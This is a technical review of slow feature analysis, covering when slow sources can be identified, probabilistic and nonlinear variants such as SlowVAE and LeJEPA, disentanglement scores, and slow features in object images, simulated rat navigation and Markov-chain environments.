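For the two sources with Δ-values of 0.1 and 0.9, the correlations between each value and the next are 0.95 and 0.55. The matrix *C* has these numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. After a 45-degree rotation, both diagonal entries are 0.75 and both off-diagonal entries have size 0.2. The squares of the four entries add up to 1.205 either way, so shrinking the off-diagonal entries is the same as enlarging the diagonal ones. This is why searching for independent outputs and searching for predictable ones can give the same answer.

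SFA's recovery of the sources depends on the assumption that their correlations with their own next values differ. If both were 0.75, *C* would be the same after any rotation. Using several delays can help. Suppose two sources both have a correlation of 0.6 after one step, but after two steps one has 0.36 and the other 0.1. SFA cannot separate them, but a method that also uses the second delay can. However, correlations at longer delays do not measure slowness. A signal that flips between 1 and −1 at every step is as fast as possible, yet it correlates perfectly with its value two steps later. Blaschke and colleagues therefore suggest giving short delays more weight. Seabrook and Wiskott note that SFA with longer delays is also popular for analysing molecular simulations, where it is called time-lagged independent component analysis.

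Because these methods use only correlations, they work for Gaussian sources, which ordinary ICA cannot separate. *Independent Component Discovery in Temporal Count Data* (2026) relies on the same condition, sufficiently distinct correlations over time, to identify the Gaussian processes behind series of counts. *Sample Dependence-Aware Blind Source Separation for Linear Causal Discovery* (2026) uses both temporal structure and non-Gaussianity.

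Correlations can also miss dependence between signals. A sine and a cosine of the same frequency are completely dependent, but their correlations forwards and backwards in time cancel, so the method of Blaschke and colleagues treats them as independent.

### Gaussian factors with equal and unequal speeds

A probabilistic model makes SFA's assumptions explicit. In 2007, Turner and Sahani described one in which each hidden factor *z*ᵢ keeps a fraction λᵢ of its value at every step and receives fresh Gaussian noise:

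*z*ᵢ(*t*) = λᵢ*z*ᵢ(*t* − 1) + noise

The observations are weighted sums of the factors plus sensor noise. If the factors have unit variance, λᵢ is the correlation between factor i and its next value, so factors with larger λᵢ change more slowly. Schüler and Wiskott (2025), in *Slow Feature Analysis as Variational Inference Objective*, explain that the most likely mixing weights under this model give linear SFA, though the match is exact only as the sensor noise goes to zero. Other researchers have since adapted the model to noisy sensors, outliers and sudden changes in the dynamics.

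The model also shows why equal speeds leave the axes undetermined. Let every factor have the same λ, and write the factors as a vector *z* with noise vector *n*. For any rotation *Q*,

*Qz*(*t*) = λ*Qz*(*t* − 1) + *Qn*(*t*)

Rotating independent Gaussian noise of equal variance gives noise of the same kind. If the factors also change at the same speed, the rotated factors obey the same equation as the true ones, and even an infinitely long recording is not enough to distinguish them. If the speeds differ, the rotated factors obey a different equation. Suppose each factor's next value is λ times its current value plus noise, with λ equal to 0.95 for one factor and 0.55 for the other. After a 45-degree rotation, the next value of each coordinate is 0.75 times its own current value, plus or minus 0.2 times that of the other coordinate, plus noise. The model excludes this solution because it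 requires each factor to evolve independently of the other.

Schüler and Wiskott extended the probabilistic reading to nonlinear functions. They used variational inference, which trains one network to estimate the hidden factors (the encoder) and another to reconstruct the input from them (the decoder). They assumed that each factor follows a random walk with Gaussian steps of unit variance. Their encoder, *g*, sees only the current input and adds unit Gaussian noise to its output. Training penalises the difference between the encoder's distribution at time *t* and the random walk's prediction from the previous step. For two Gaussians with the same covariance, that difference is half the squared distance between their means, so over the whole recording the penalty is

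½ Σ ‖*g*(*x*ₜ) − *g*(*x*ₜ₋₁)‖²

This is the slowness objective without ordering. The reconstruction error replaces SFA's constraints, because constant outputs would make reconstruction impossible and, with only a few outputs available, repeated information would leave less room for the rest. Very small outputs would also be lost in the encoder's noise. Schüler and Wiskott stress that this objective is not fully equivalent to nonlinear SFA. Like the unweighted losses described earlier, the penalty stays the same when the outputs are rotated, and a flexible decoder can undo the rotation. The objective can therefore find a slow subspace but not the axes within it.

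### Gaussian factors behind a nonlinear mixture

LeJEPA trains an encoder to give similar outputs for two related views, such as neighbouring video frames, while keeping the distribution of the outputs Gaussian. The first goal is equivalent to minimising the sum of SFA's Δ-values. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) consider nonlinear mixtures of independent Gaussian factors with equal speeds, meaning that all the factors have the same correlation ρ between views. They prove that if the encoder has one output per factor, every optimal solution is a rotation of the true factors, possibly with a reflection.

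The proof uses the Hermite polynomials, which are the harmonics of a Gaussian source. A Hermite polynomial of degree *d* has a correlation of ρ^*d* between the two views. If ρ is 0.9, the correlation is 0.9 for a linear function of the factors, 0.81 for a quadratic one and 0.73 for a cubic one. Any nonlinear distortion therefore lowers the correlation, so the best outputs are all linear.

The same calculation reconciles this result with SFA's redundant copies. If the sources have equal speeds, every linear function of them is slower than every nonlinear one, so no copies appear among the first outputs, but the axes are arbitrary. Unequal speeds fix the axes but can let copies come first. If the two correlations are 0.95 and 0.55, for example, ten copies of the first source are slower than the second source. A small difference in speed can avoid both problems. With correlations of 0.95 and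 0.92, the square of the slower source has a correlation of only 0.90, so the first two outputs of an unrestricted SFA would be the two sources, in order. For slow Gaussian sources, this holds as long as the largest Δ-value is less than about twice the smallest.

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero also prove a converse. Among factors that evolve independently, with stable statistics and additive noise, only Gaussian ones allow this linear recovery. For other factors, the slowest function is monotonic but nonlinear. For a uniformly distributed factor, for example, it is a cosine. *Provable Affine Identifiability of Nonlinear CCA under Latent Distributional Priors* (2025) derives a similar guarantee for nonlinear canonical correlation analysis, which finds the most strongly correlated functions of two views and also whitens its outputs.

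In simulations, linear functions of the learned outputs explained more than 99.9% of the variance in up to 2,048 factors. With 4,096 factors the figure fell to 66%, but larger training batches restored it to 99.9%.

A test with images of a two-jointed robot arm was less favourable. When the experimenters drew the joint angles from the theory's Gaussian process, the encoder recovered them well, with an *R*² (the share of variance explained) of up to 0.95. With movements from an arm trained to reach targets, results depended on the gap between frames. At a gap of two frames, the *R*² was 0.73 for the first joint and 0.01 for the second, whose Δ-value was about four times as large. At eight frames, the ratio of the Δ-values had fallen to just over two, and the *R*² was 0.80 for the first joint and 0.78 for the second. We would expect this if copies of the slower joint had displaced the faster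 one at short gaps. But the movements were also far from Gaussian and the angles wrapped around at their limits, so we can't isolate the cause from this test.

### Scores for disentanglement

An *R*² computed from all the outputs together is unaffected by a rotation. To find out whether single coordinates match single factors, researchers use other scores, which all require the true factors. Three common ones, usually multiplied by 100, are:

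- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each factor with a different coordinate, choosing the pairs that correlate most strongly overall, and averages the absolute correlations.
- The mutual information gap (MIG) measures how much information each coordinate gives about a factor. It takes the difference between the two most informative coordinates, divides it by the factor's entropy (its total information) and averages over the factors.
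- The DCI disentanglement score (for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) trains a predictor of each factor from all the coordinates. A coordinate scores 1 if it matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them, and the more important coordinates count more in the average.

Suppose a toy is on the left or right of the view (*a* = −1 or 1) and a lamp is off or on (*b* = −1 or 1), with all four combinations equally common. Rotating *a* and *b* by 45 degrees gives the mixtures from the first section, (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2. These mixtures are still uncorrelated, and they are just as slow as *a* and *b* if the toy and the lamp change independently and equally often.

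| Representation | *R*² | MCC | MIG | DCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 1 | 71 | 0 | 0 |

Each rotated coordinate has a correlation of 0.71 with each factor. Half the time the coordinate is zero and gives no information about the toy's position, and the rest of the time it reveals the position. Each coordinate therefore gives half a bit of information about the position, so the gap between them is zero.

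The MCC and MIG can differ for the same representation. If a factor *s* is equally often −1, 0 and 1 and a representation contains both *s* and *s*², the MCC is 100 because it excludes the unused coordinate, but the MIG is only 42 because *s*² also gives a lot of information about *s*. A low MCC can also be misleading. Klindt and colleagues measured it with rank correlations, which allow for monotonic distortion, but the score is still low when a network encodes an angle as a smooth wave, or separates a set of shapes clearly but orders them differently.

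### Sparse changes fix the axes

Klindt and colleagues found that sparse changes over time can also fix the axes, even when all the factors are equally slow. They measured more than 300,000 changes in the position and size of objects between frames of real video, using object outlines from YouTube clips and from street scenes in the KITTI driving dataset. Most changes were tiny and a few were very large. They fitted these changes with a density proportional to exp(−λ|*c*|^α), where *c* is the change, λ sets the scale and α sets the shape. A smaller α gives a sharper peak and heavier tails; a Gaussian has α = 2 and a Laplace distribution has α = 1. The fitted values of α were between 0.44 and 0.69, so the changes were sparser than the Gaussian steps that probabilistic SFA assumes.

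If only one of two factors changes in a step, by one unit, the change is (1, 0), which becomes (0.71, 0.71) after a 45-degree rotation. The sum of squares is 1 in both cases, so the two are equally likely under a Gaussian model. The sum of absolute values rises from 1 to 1.41, so the step is less likely under a Laplace model after the rotation. Some diagonal steps are more likely on the rotated axes, but the average log-likelihood is higher on the true axes. If both factors change by independent Laplace amounts with an average size of 1, the average sum of absolute values is 2 on the true axes and 2.12 after the rotation.

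Klindt and colleagues turned this into a theorem. It assumes that:

- the factors are independent, and at the first of two successive moments each has a standard Gaussian distribution
- their changes follow the density above, with α below 2, and the model uses the correct α and λ
- different factor values always give different images, through a function that is differentiable almost everywhere
- the model reproduces the distribution of image pairs exactly

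The proof that the learned factors equal the true ones, except for order and sign, starts with the function *h* that relates the two sets. This function must leave the distribution of pairs unchanged. Comparing pairs in which nothing changes shows that *h* preserves each point's distance from the origin. It must therefore also preserve the sum of |*c*|^α for every change, where *c* is the change in each factor. The Mazur–Ulam theorem, a result about distance-preserving functions, then makes *h* linear apart from a possible shift. As a result, *h* must turn a unit step along one axis into a step for which the sum of *c*² and the sum of |*c*|^α are both 1. When α is below 2, only a unit step along an axis satisfies both conditions. When α is 2, the conditions are identical and every rotation satisfies them. The Mazur–Ulam theorem applies to distances that come from a norm, which here requires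 α to be at least 1, so the measured values of α around 0.5 would need a further argument.

### How well SlowVAE works

Klindt and colleagues built SlowVAE on this theorem. It is a variational autoencoder, a network trained to encode images as a few noisy numbers and reconstruct the images from them, with an added penalty for changes between successive codes. The penalty is based on a Laplace distribution, which corresponds to α = 1. They chose this value because it gives a simple formula, although the data suggested about 0.5.

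They compared it with two methods that also learn from pairs of images: permutation-contrastive learning (PCL), by Hyvärinen and Morioka, and Ada-GVAE, by Locatello and colleagues, which assumes that only some factors differ within a pair. The first test below used dSprites, a set of images of simple shapes, with artificial changes drawn from a Laplace distribution. Natural Sprites consists of similar shapes that move and change size as objects did in the YouTube videos. KITTI Masks contains real outlines of pedestrians. The scores are averages over ten training runs.

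| Data and score | PCL | Ada-GVAE | SlowVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, MCC | 67.9 | 56.9 | 69.8 |
| dSprites, MIG | 19.2 | 21.8 | 29.5 |
| dSprites, DCI | 52.0 | 39.0 | 65.4 |
| Natural Sprites (discrete values), MCC | 50.2 | 51.6 | 52.6 |
| Natural Sprites (discrete values), MIG | 7.8 | 14.5 | 11.7 |
| Natural Sprites (discrete values), DCI | 14.3 | 21.8 | 18.9 |
| KITTI Masks, frames 0.05 s apart, MCC | 52.6 | 62.6 | 66.1 |
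| KITTI Masks, frames 0.15 s apart, MCC | 58.5 | 67.6 | 79.6 |

SlowVAE did best on dSprites and KITTI Masks, but on Natural Sprites the methods were close and all scored low. On Shapes3D, a set of rendered rooms, it trailed Ada-GVAE, with a median DCI score of about 86 compared with a published 94.6. Even the good results fall far short of the theorem's perfect recovery, which would give an MCC of 100 for factors that have a natural order.

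To test whether sparsity was responsible for the gains, Klindt and colleagues replaced the Laplace penalty with a Gaussian one and tried six strengths. On dSprites the best DCI score fell from 65.4 to 22.9, and on Natural Sprites with continuous values the best MCC fell from 49.1 to 35.2. These results support the theory. But on KITTI Masks, the most realistic data, the best Gaussian version scored 63.1 at the shorter gap and 78.2 at the longer one, within a few points of SlowVAE, although it was more sensitive to the strength of the penalty. Sparsity may therefore matter less there than the theorem suggests.

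SlowVAE also did well when its assumptions were plainly wrong. On a version of dSprites in which the changed factors jumped to random new values, its MCC was 58.8, compared with 46.0 for Ada-GVAE and 41.6 for PCL. The theorem doesn't explain this result, so part of SlowVAE's success probably comes from something other than the property the proof relies on.

### Learning by telling times apart

Hyvärinen and Morioka proposed two methods that recover nonlinear sources without looking for slow outputs. Klindt and colleagues explain that this line of work assumes the sources depend on an additional observed variable, such as the time index or past states.

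Time-contrastive learning cuts a recording into segments and trains a network to recognise which segment an observation came from. The method requires the statistics of the sources to differ between segments. A hiss that is loud in some segments and quiet in others would help even though it changes at every step, but a slow source whose statistics never change would not.

Permutation-contrastive learning trains a network to tell real pairs of successive observations from false pairs, in which the second observation comes from a random time. To succeed, the network must capture how each source depends on its own past, so the method applies to fast but predictable sources as well as slow ones. According to Klindt and colleagues, it recovers each source up to an arbitrary distortion and needs a further step of linear ICA. The theory also requires α to be above 1, so it doesn't cover the sparse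 changes they measured in video.

Hyvärinen and Morioka found that permutation-contrastive learning (PCL) worked reasonably well on sources whose changes over time follow a Laplace distribution. Klindt and colleagues repeated that test with 20 sources, using the SlowVAE assumptions in an invertible network instead of an autoencoder. With one layer of mixing, the average correlation with the true sources was 0.997 for their method and 0.998 for PCL. With five layers, the correlations were 0.975 and 0.902. Giving PCL the same invertible network lowered its correlation to 0.876, so the choice of network does not explain the difference. However, the data matched the Laplace assumption built into their method.

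More recent work combines these kinds of evidence. *Identifiable Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders for Nonlinear and Nonstationary Spatio-Temporal Blind Source Separation* (2025) uses the time and place of an observation together with the observations just before it. *Where Latents Belong and How They Flow* (2026) groups the temporal approaches by whether they rely on statistics that change over time, dependence between successive states, or sparse influences of one factor on another.

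### When the true factors are correlated

All the guarantees so far assume independent factors, but real factors often vary together. For example, a pedestrian walking towards a camera appears larger and lower in the picture with each step.

SFA's decorrelation constraint then prevents it from returning the factors themselves. Suppose *a* and *b* have unit variance and a correlation of 0.5, and the first slow feature is *a*. Among the weighted sums of the two, the only possible second feature, apart from its sign, is

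(*b* − 0.5*a*)/√0.75

The feature has a correlation of 0.87 with *b*, so a person would probably label it "*b*". But it measures how far *b* is above or below the value that *a* predicts. If *a* is the pedestrian's vertical position and *b* is size, a high value means "large for that position". A child close to the camera and an adult further away could have the same size in the image but different values of this feature.

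Klindt and colleagues tested how dependence between factors affects SlowVAE. They shuffled the changes of each factor in Natural Sprites separately, which removed the relationships between factors but kept the changes sparse. With discrete values, shuffling lowered the MCC slightly, from 52.6 to 49.9. With continuous values, it raised the MCC from 49.1 to 52.9, but this difference was not statistically significant. Dependence therefore did no clear harm, though the scores were low either way, so the test might have missed a moderate effect.

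Some newer methods weaken the assumption that the factors are independent. They let each factor depend on the earlier values of all the factors and require only the new random part of each change to be independent. Two factors can then be correlated at every instant because one influences the other over time. *Hierarchical Action Learning for Weakly-Supervised Action Segmentation* (2026) lists three methods, LEAP, TDRL and CtrlNS, that rely on independent noise of this kind or on each factor having only a few influences. These assumptions suit data in which factors affect one another with a delay. They don't cover two factors that receive the same random shock at the same moment, such as the size and vertical position of a pedestrian who suddenly steps forward.

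## What slow features encode in images and in moving agents

In experiments with rendered images and simulated animals, the experimenter knows every factor behind the input and can check what each slow feature encodes. How easy the features are to interpret depends on whether a single output encodes a factor or several outputs must be combined to recover it.

The number of outputs SFA needs to encode a factor depends on the kind of factor. One output can encode a position between two walls, because its first harmonic only rises or only falls from one wall to the other. An angle needs two outputs, its sine and cosine. A continuous function that returns to its starting value after a full turn takes nearly all its values at least twice, so one output cannot tell all directions apart. If all directions are equally common and turning is equally fast everywhere, the sine and cosine are equally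 slow, so the choice of zero direction is arbitrary.

Identity usually needs several outputs too. Franzius, Wilbert and Wiskott (2008), in *Invariant Object Recognition with Slow Feature Analysis*, explain that the best slow code for *N* objects consists of up to *N* − 1 uncorrelated step functions, each constant while the same object stays in view. If every object is equally likely to follow any other, all of these functions have the same Δ-value, so slowness doesn't favour an output that identifies one object over an output that mixes several. The outputs together distinguish the objects, but a single output need not correspond to any one object.

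### From small patches to whole objects

Wiskott and Sejnowski's 2002 tests used a network with a one-dimensional retina. The same network could learn to ignore a pattern's position, size, rotation or contrast, depending only on which of these varied in the training sequence. Several outputs together encoded the pattern's identity.

Berkes and Wiskott applied second-degree SFA to small windows that shifted, turned and zoomed across natural photographs. Many of the outputs resembled complex cells, neurons in the primary visual cortex that respond to stripes or edges of a certain orientation wherever the light and dark parts fall within a small region. Some also shared finer properties with these cells, such as a preference for one direction of movement. A person can therefore describe what each output responds to, but it is only a local pattern. Finding the orientation of an edge would require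 comparing many outputs with different preferences.

This resemblance is weaker evidence for slowness as a principle of vision than it first appears. Earlier work had explained complex cells by sparseness, the principle that only a few units should be active at a time, and some researchers concluded that slowness would give the same result. *Slowness and Sparseness Have Diverging Effects on Complex Cell Learning* (Lies, Häfner and Bethge, 2014) compared two methods that differ only in whether they maximise slowness or sparseness. The two produced substantially different filters on natural films and on shifted, rotated and scaled images. *Slow Feature Analysis on Retinal Waves Leads to V1 Complex Cells* (2014) trained SFA on simulated retinal waves, the spontaneous activity that sweeps across the retina before an animal can see. These waves contain no objects, so smoothly moving patterns may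 be enough to produce features like those of complex cells.

Franzius, Wilbert and Wiskott then applied SFA to images of whole objects. They rendered grey images of 128 by 128 pixels, each showing either a cluster of six textured spheres or a model fish on a white background. Position and viewing angle followed a random walk, and the object changed about once every thousand frames. A network with four layers of second-degree SFA learned from five objects of one type and produced 512 outputs. The tests added five objects the network had not seen.

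The network's outputs mixed the factors. Franzius and colleagues attribute this to the limited set of functions the network can compute, and call such mixing "practically impossible to avoid in complex applications". They therefore fitted a linear regression from all the outputs to the known positions and angles. For identity, they used a classifier that gives each image the most common label among the eight images with the most similar outputs. They fitted both the regression and the classifier on half of the test images and tested them on the other half.

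| | Spheres, trained | Spheres, new | Fish, trained | Fish, new | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in horizontal position | 5% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 28.9% |
| Error in vertical position | 5% | 7% | 5% | 14% | 28.9% |
| Correct identity | 96.4% | 96.6% | 97.7% | 99.2% | 20% |

Position errors are percentages of the full range, and the chance level is the error from always guessing the middle. The last row shows that the network's outputs separate unfamiliar objects, but the classifier was given labelled examples of those objects, so the result doesn't show that the network can recognise them unaided.

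For the spheres, the error was about 15 degrees for rotation in the image plane and 16 degrees for rotation in depth, compared with 104 degrees by chance. For the fish, the error was 36 degrees, largely because a fish looks similar from the front and from behind. These results required a separate regression for each object. Reading an object's angle therefore required knowing which object it was, so the code for angle was not independent of identity.

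The regressions show that SFA was mainly responsible for making the angle and identity linearly decodable. A linear readout can't recover either from raw pixels, and regression after the same nonlinear expansions without SFA was close to chance. With SFA, both could be expressed as weighted sums of its outputs, but finding the weights required labels.

### Slow features as generative factors

If slow features capture the factors behind an image, we should be able to produce new images from them. Menne, Schüler and Wiskott tested this in *Exploring Slow Feature Analysis for Extracting Generative Latent Factors* (2021), using 64-by-64-pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained an encoder with a gradient-based form of SFA to reduce each image to a few numbers, and used a decoder to rebuild the image from them.

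Most of these tests replaced the order of frames in time with a table of which images are neighbours. SFA then looks for outputs that differ little between neighbours. In one test, the table linked each digit to the next and 9 back to 0, and the outputs placed the digits around a circle in numerical order. The shape of a 7 does not place it between a 6 and an 8, so this arrangement came entirely from the table.

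Results with two factors depended on which factors varied. When a digit's rotation and size varied, two of the three outputs encoded rotation as a circle and the third encoded size. The circle's radius changed slightly with size, but the third output could be interpreted almost independently of the other two. When rotation and identity varied, some digits overlapped in the third output and the decoder's images were poor.

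Moving digits gave the worst results. Menne and colleagues placed them on an 18-by-18 grid of positions and also varied either rotation or identity. The three outputs traced a saddle-shaped surface. The decoder recovered position precisely but could hardly recover rotation or identity.

Menne and colleagues suggest that position was much slower than the other factor. The theory of harmonics also explains the saddle shape of the third output. On a square grid, the three slowest functions of position are the first harmonics of the two coordinates, *u* and *v*, and their product *uv*, with relative Δ-values of 1, 1 and 2. The next harmonics have a value of 4. A surface whose height is *uv* is a saddle, so the third output probably repeated the position instead of encoding the digit. Menne and colleagues found that more outputs did not help, which would fit this explanation if the extra outputs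 encoded further functions of position.

Training two encoders solved the problem. One treated all images of the same digit as neighbours, and the other treated images as neighbours if their positions differed by at most two pixels. One output then gave the digit and two gave the position, with only a slight dependence between them. But the first encoder's table of neighbours contains the digit identity of every image, so that encoder was given this information during training.

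To generate new images, Menne and colleagues applied one more rotation, using ICA to align the axes with the factors, and then fitted a simple distribution to each factor. Random draws from these distributions decoded into recognisable digits. They judged the representations from plots and sample images, without disentanglement scores, so their results are hard to compare with those of methods such as SlowVAE.

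### Place and heading in a simulated rat

An animal exploring a room has two coordinates of position and one of heading, the direction its head points. In a 2007 study, Franzius and colleagues simulated a rat's 320-degree view inside a rectangular room with textured walls. Each frame contained 38,400 numbers, which three layers of second-degree SFA reduced to a short list of slow features.

Whether these features encode place or heading depends on how the rat moves. Suppose it turns at *r* full circles per second and moves at *u* room lengths per second along the room's longer side. (Both are root-mean-square speeds, and turning is independent of walking.) The heading in radians then changes at a rate of 2π*r*, so the slowest functions of heading, its sine and cosine, have a Δ-value of (2π*r*)². The slowest function of position is half a cosine wave along the room, with a Δ-value of (π*u*)².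 The ratio of the two is

Δ(heading) / Δ(position) = (2π*r*)² / (π*u*)² = 4(*r*/*u*)²

Heading therefore comes first if *r*/*u* is below one half, and position comes first if it is above.

Franzius and colleagues tested both extremes. With *r*/*u* at 32, the slowest function of heading has a Δ-value 4,096 times that of the slowest function of position, and none of the first 32 outputs depended on heading. The first output rose from south to north and the second varied along the east-west axis, so each coordinate had its own output. Later outputs were higher harmonics and products. With *r*/*u* at 0.08, the slowest function of position has a Δ-value about 39 times that of the slowest function of heading, and the outputs were almost independent of position. The first two followed the sine and cosine of the heading, and later ones the sines and cosines of its multiples.

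Both simulations used the same room, textures and lower two network layers. Only the rat's path differed, and this changed what the first feature encoded. What a slow coordinate encodes therefore depends on the path through the scene as well as the scene itself.

In another simulation, the rat had to keep its head within 90 degrees of its direction of travel, and SFA found mainly position. When Franzius and colleagues gave less weight to moments of rapid turning, SFA found features for heading from the same kind of movement. The separation between heading and position was less complete than before, and the seventh and eighth features also depended on position.

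In a third simulation, the rat kept looking at a spot on the wall while it walked, and the spot moved slowly. The features varied with the spot's location, regardless of the rat's position. They showed diagonal stripes when plotted against heading, but simple waves when plotted against the location of the spot. Someone who tried to explain these features using only position and heading would have concluded that they had no clear meaning.

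### From waves to place cells

Place cells, neurons in the rat hippocampus, fire mainly when the animal is in one small area, whereas slow features are waves that extend across the whole room. Franzius and colleagues turned these waves into local responses with a further linear step, using either ICA or a simpler learning rule in which units compete. Both methods produce a sparse code, in which each unit is inactive most of the time.

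A linear step is enough because waves can add up at one point and cancel elsewhere. On a track of length *L*, for example, one can subtract the second harmonic from the fourth:

cos(4π*s*/*L*) − cos(2π*s*/*L*)

This equals 2 in the middle of the track, 0 at both ends and −1 a quarter of the way from either end. Adding more harmonics makes the peak narrower.

In the simulation with fast turning, ICA combined the first 16 slow features into 16 outputs, most of which responded at a single location, whatever the heading. In the simulation with slow turning, it combined eight features into outputs that mostly responded to a single direction, like the head-direction cells found in rats. In the simulation with the moving spot on the wall, the outputs responded to views of one part of the room, like cells found in monkeys.

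ICA only rotates the slow features, so the sparse outputs contain the same information in a different form. A single slow feature can encode the rat's position along one wall, while a sparse output indicates whether the rat is near a particular spot, so it takes many of them to locate the rat anywhere in the room. Both codes can be interpretable, but the sparse code is not disentangled.

When the simulated rat ran on a track ten times as long as it was wide, it turned round mostly at the ends. Six of ten sparse outputs each responded only when the rat was at a certain place and facing a certain direction. Place cells in real rats on such tracks also tend to fire in only one direction of travel. Schönfeld and Wiskott (2015), in *Modeling place field activity with hierarchical slow feature analysis*, later used a similar network to reproduce the main findings of six experiments with rats, including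 ones in which the experimenters moved landmarks or stretched the enclosure.

The model has no memory and depends entirely on vision, so it doesn't explain how real place cells keep firing in the right places for several minutes without external cues. It also fails to match grid cells, which fire at many locations arranged in a hexagonal pattern. Seabrook and Wiskott point out that the pattern of the slow features depends on the shape of the walls, so a rectangular room gives a rectangular pattern.

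### Using slow features to navigate

Interpretable features might also help an agent navigate. In *Interpretable Brain-Inspired Representations Improve RL Performance on Visual Navigation Tasks*, Lange, Engelhardt and colleagues (2024) trained agents to reach a red cube in simple 3D environments. Each agent saw a colour image of 60 by 80 pixels and could turn left, turn right or step forward.

A three-layer SFA network learned 32 features from 80,000 frames of random movement, with the cube removed. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then learned to act using these features. Lange and colleagues compared the SFA features with 32 PCA features fitted to the same frames, and with convolutional neural networks trained on the task.

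Some individual features were easy to interpret. In an environment with four rooms of different colours, the first feature had a different, nearly constant value in each room. In a star-shaped maze, another feature was strongly positive only in the central room. Information about heading was mostly spread across later features, and Lange and colleagues recovered it to within a few degrees by fitting its sine and cosine to all 32 features.

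The same regression worked about as well on the PCA features, so heading can be recovered well from a whole list of features without SFA. Individually, though, only a few PCA features gave a recognisable map of location, and these were noisier than the SFA maps. The regression produced almost nothing but noise on the convolutional network's features.

The table gives the average number of steps per episode for five trained agents of each kind, so lower is better. In the first star maze task the cube was always in the same arm, and in the second it could be anywhere. The last column comes from people who could see a map.

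| Task | SFA | Convolutional network | PCA | Random moves | People with a map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star maze, fixed cube | 69 | 415 | 773 | 1,134 | 36 |
| Star maze, cube anywhere | 147 | 309 | 1,005 | 1,073 | 16 |
| Two identical rooms | 277 | 266 | 179 | 300 | 76 |
| Four coloured rooms | 232 | 187 | 222 | 231 | 53 |

SFA helped greatly in the star maze. When the cube was in a fixed place, the best SFA agent turned towards it at once, even when it was out of sight, while the best agent with the convolutional network walked in circles until it saw the cube. A second convolutional network, with a layout similar to the SFA network's, did worse than the first in every task, which suggests that the slowness objective mattered more than the architecture.

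The other two tasks show the limits of slow features. The two identical rooms violate the condition that different positions must give different images, so SFA gave the same values in both rooms and the agent often set off in the wrong direction. In the four coloured rooms, the features encoded location and were easy to interpret, but they seem to have left out the cube, which the task required. The SFA agent ignored the cube even when it was in view, and did no better than random movement. The cube's absence from the training frames can't fully explain this, since the PCA agent was trained without the cube too and still tended to approach it.

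### Slow features on a finite set of states

The dependence on movement becomes exact when the agent has a finite number of possible states, such as the squares of a grid. Assume that the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. Let *P*ᵢⱼ be the probability of moving from state *i* to state *j*, and μᵢ the share of time that the agent spends in state *i*. A feature is then just a list of values, one for each state, and its Δ-value is

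Δ(*g*) = Σ μᵢ*P*ᵢⱼ(*g*ᵢ − *g*ⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all pairs of states. A slow feature gives similar values to states that the agent often moves between.

This sum contains a graph Laplacian. Draw a link between every two states, with a weight *W*ᵢⱼ equal to the average of μᵢ*P*ᵢⱼ and μⱼ*P*ⱼᵢ, which measures how often the agent moves between them in either direction. Let *D* be the diagonal matrix of the shares μᵢ. The Laplacian is *L* = *D* − *W*, and the Δ-value equals 2*g*ᵀ*Lg*. The variance of a zero-mean feature is *g*ᵀ*Dg*, so SFA becomes the generalised eigenvalue problem

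2*Lg* = λ*Dg*

In *Slow Feature Analysis on Markov Chains from Goal-Directed Behavior*, Schüler, Seabrook and Wiskott (2025) derive the same problem and note that it also underlies earlier representations for reinforcement learning.

For example, suppose three rooms A, B and C lie in a row. At each step the agent tries to go left or right with equal probability, and stays put if a wall blocks it. It spends a third of its time in each room. The slowest feature has the values 1.22, 0 and −1.22 in A, B and C, with a Δ-value of 1, and gives the order of the rooms. The second has the values 0.71, −1.41 and 0.71, with a Δ-value of 3. It separates the middle room from the end rooms, but the first feature already does that.

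The successor representation describes each state by where the agent is likely to go next. Its entry for states *i* and *j* is the expected number of visits to *j* after starting in *i*, with each further step into the future counting less by a factor γ. As a matrix, it is

*I* + γ*P* + γ²*P*² + …

where *I* is the identity matrix. With γ = 0.9, an agent starting in room A has expected counts of 4.36 for A, 3.10 for B and 2.54 for C.

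An eigenvector of *P* with eigenvalue *p* is also an eigenvector of the successor representation, with eigenvalue 1/(1 − γ*p*). If the agent's movements have the same statistics forwards and backwards in time, as they do here, the vector is also a slow feature with a Δ-value of 2(1 − *p*). A larger *p* means a slower feature and a larger eigenvalue in the successor representation, so both methods rank the vectors in the same order. In the example, *p* is 0.5 for the first slow feature and −0.5 for the second.

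SFA matches the successor representation less directly when an agent's movement would look different in reverse. Seabrook and Wiskott show that SFA then works with an average of the actual movement and its reversal. If an agent always walks clockwise around a ring of rooms, SFA finds the same features as for an agent that steps in either direction at random, whereas the successor representation differs between the two. Getting the averaged version of the successor representation from SFA requires replacing the Δ-value with a sum of correlations over many delays, with less weight on longer delays.

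Seabrook and Wiskott also simulated a million random steps on a grid of 15 by 10 squares. The resulting features resembled the products of cosines that the 2007 theory predicts for a rectangular room. However, the input was much easier to work with than a rat's view, because each square had its own input that was 1 when the agent was there and 0 otherwise. Since this input already identified the agent's location, the simulation shows how SFA organises known places but does not show that it can find them in images.

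### How a goal changes the features

An agent that has learned to seek a reward no longer moves at random. If the agent in the three-room example now goes towards room A with probability 0.8 at each step, the slowest feature changes even though the rooms and doors stay the same.

| | Room A | Room B | Room C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time, random movement | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| First slow feature | 1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |
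| Share of time, preferring A | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| First slow feature | 0.47 | −0.94 | −3.74 |

The feature still gives the order of the rooms, but the step from B to C is now twice as large as the step from A to B. The unit-variance constraint partly explains this. State *i* contributes μᵢ*g*ᵢ² to the variance, and these contributions must add up to 1, so the value in a state can't exceed 1/√μᵢ in size. A rarely visited state can therefore have a more extreme value than one the agent visits often.

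Even a weak preference for one direction has a large effect in a bigger environment. Schüler and colleagues studied a row of 200 states in which the agent moved right with probability 0.48 instead of 0.5. It visits the right-hand end about eight million times less often than the left-hand end. All the features became nearly flat where the agent spent most of its time and steep where it hardly went.

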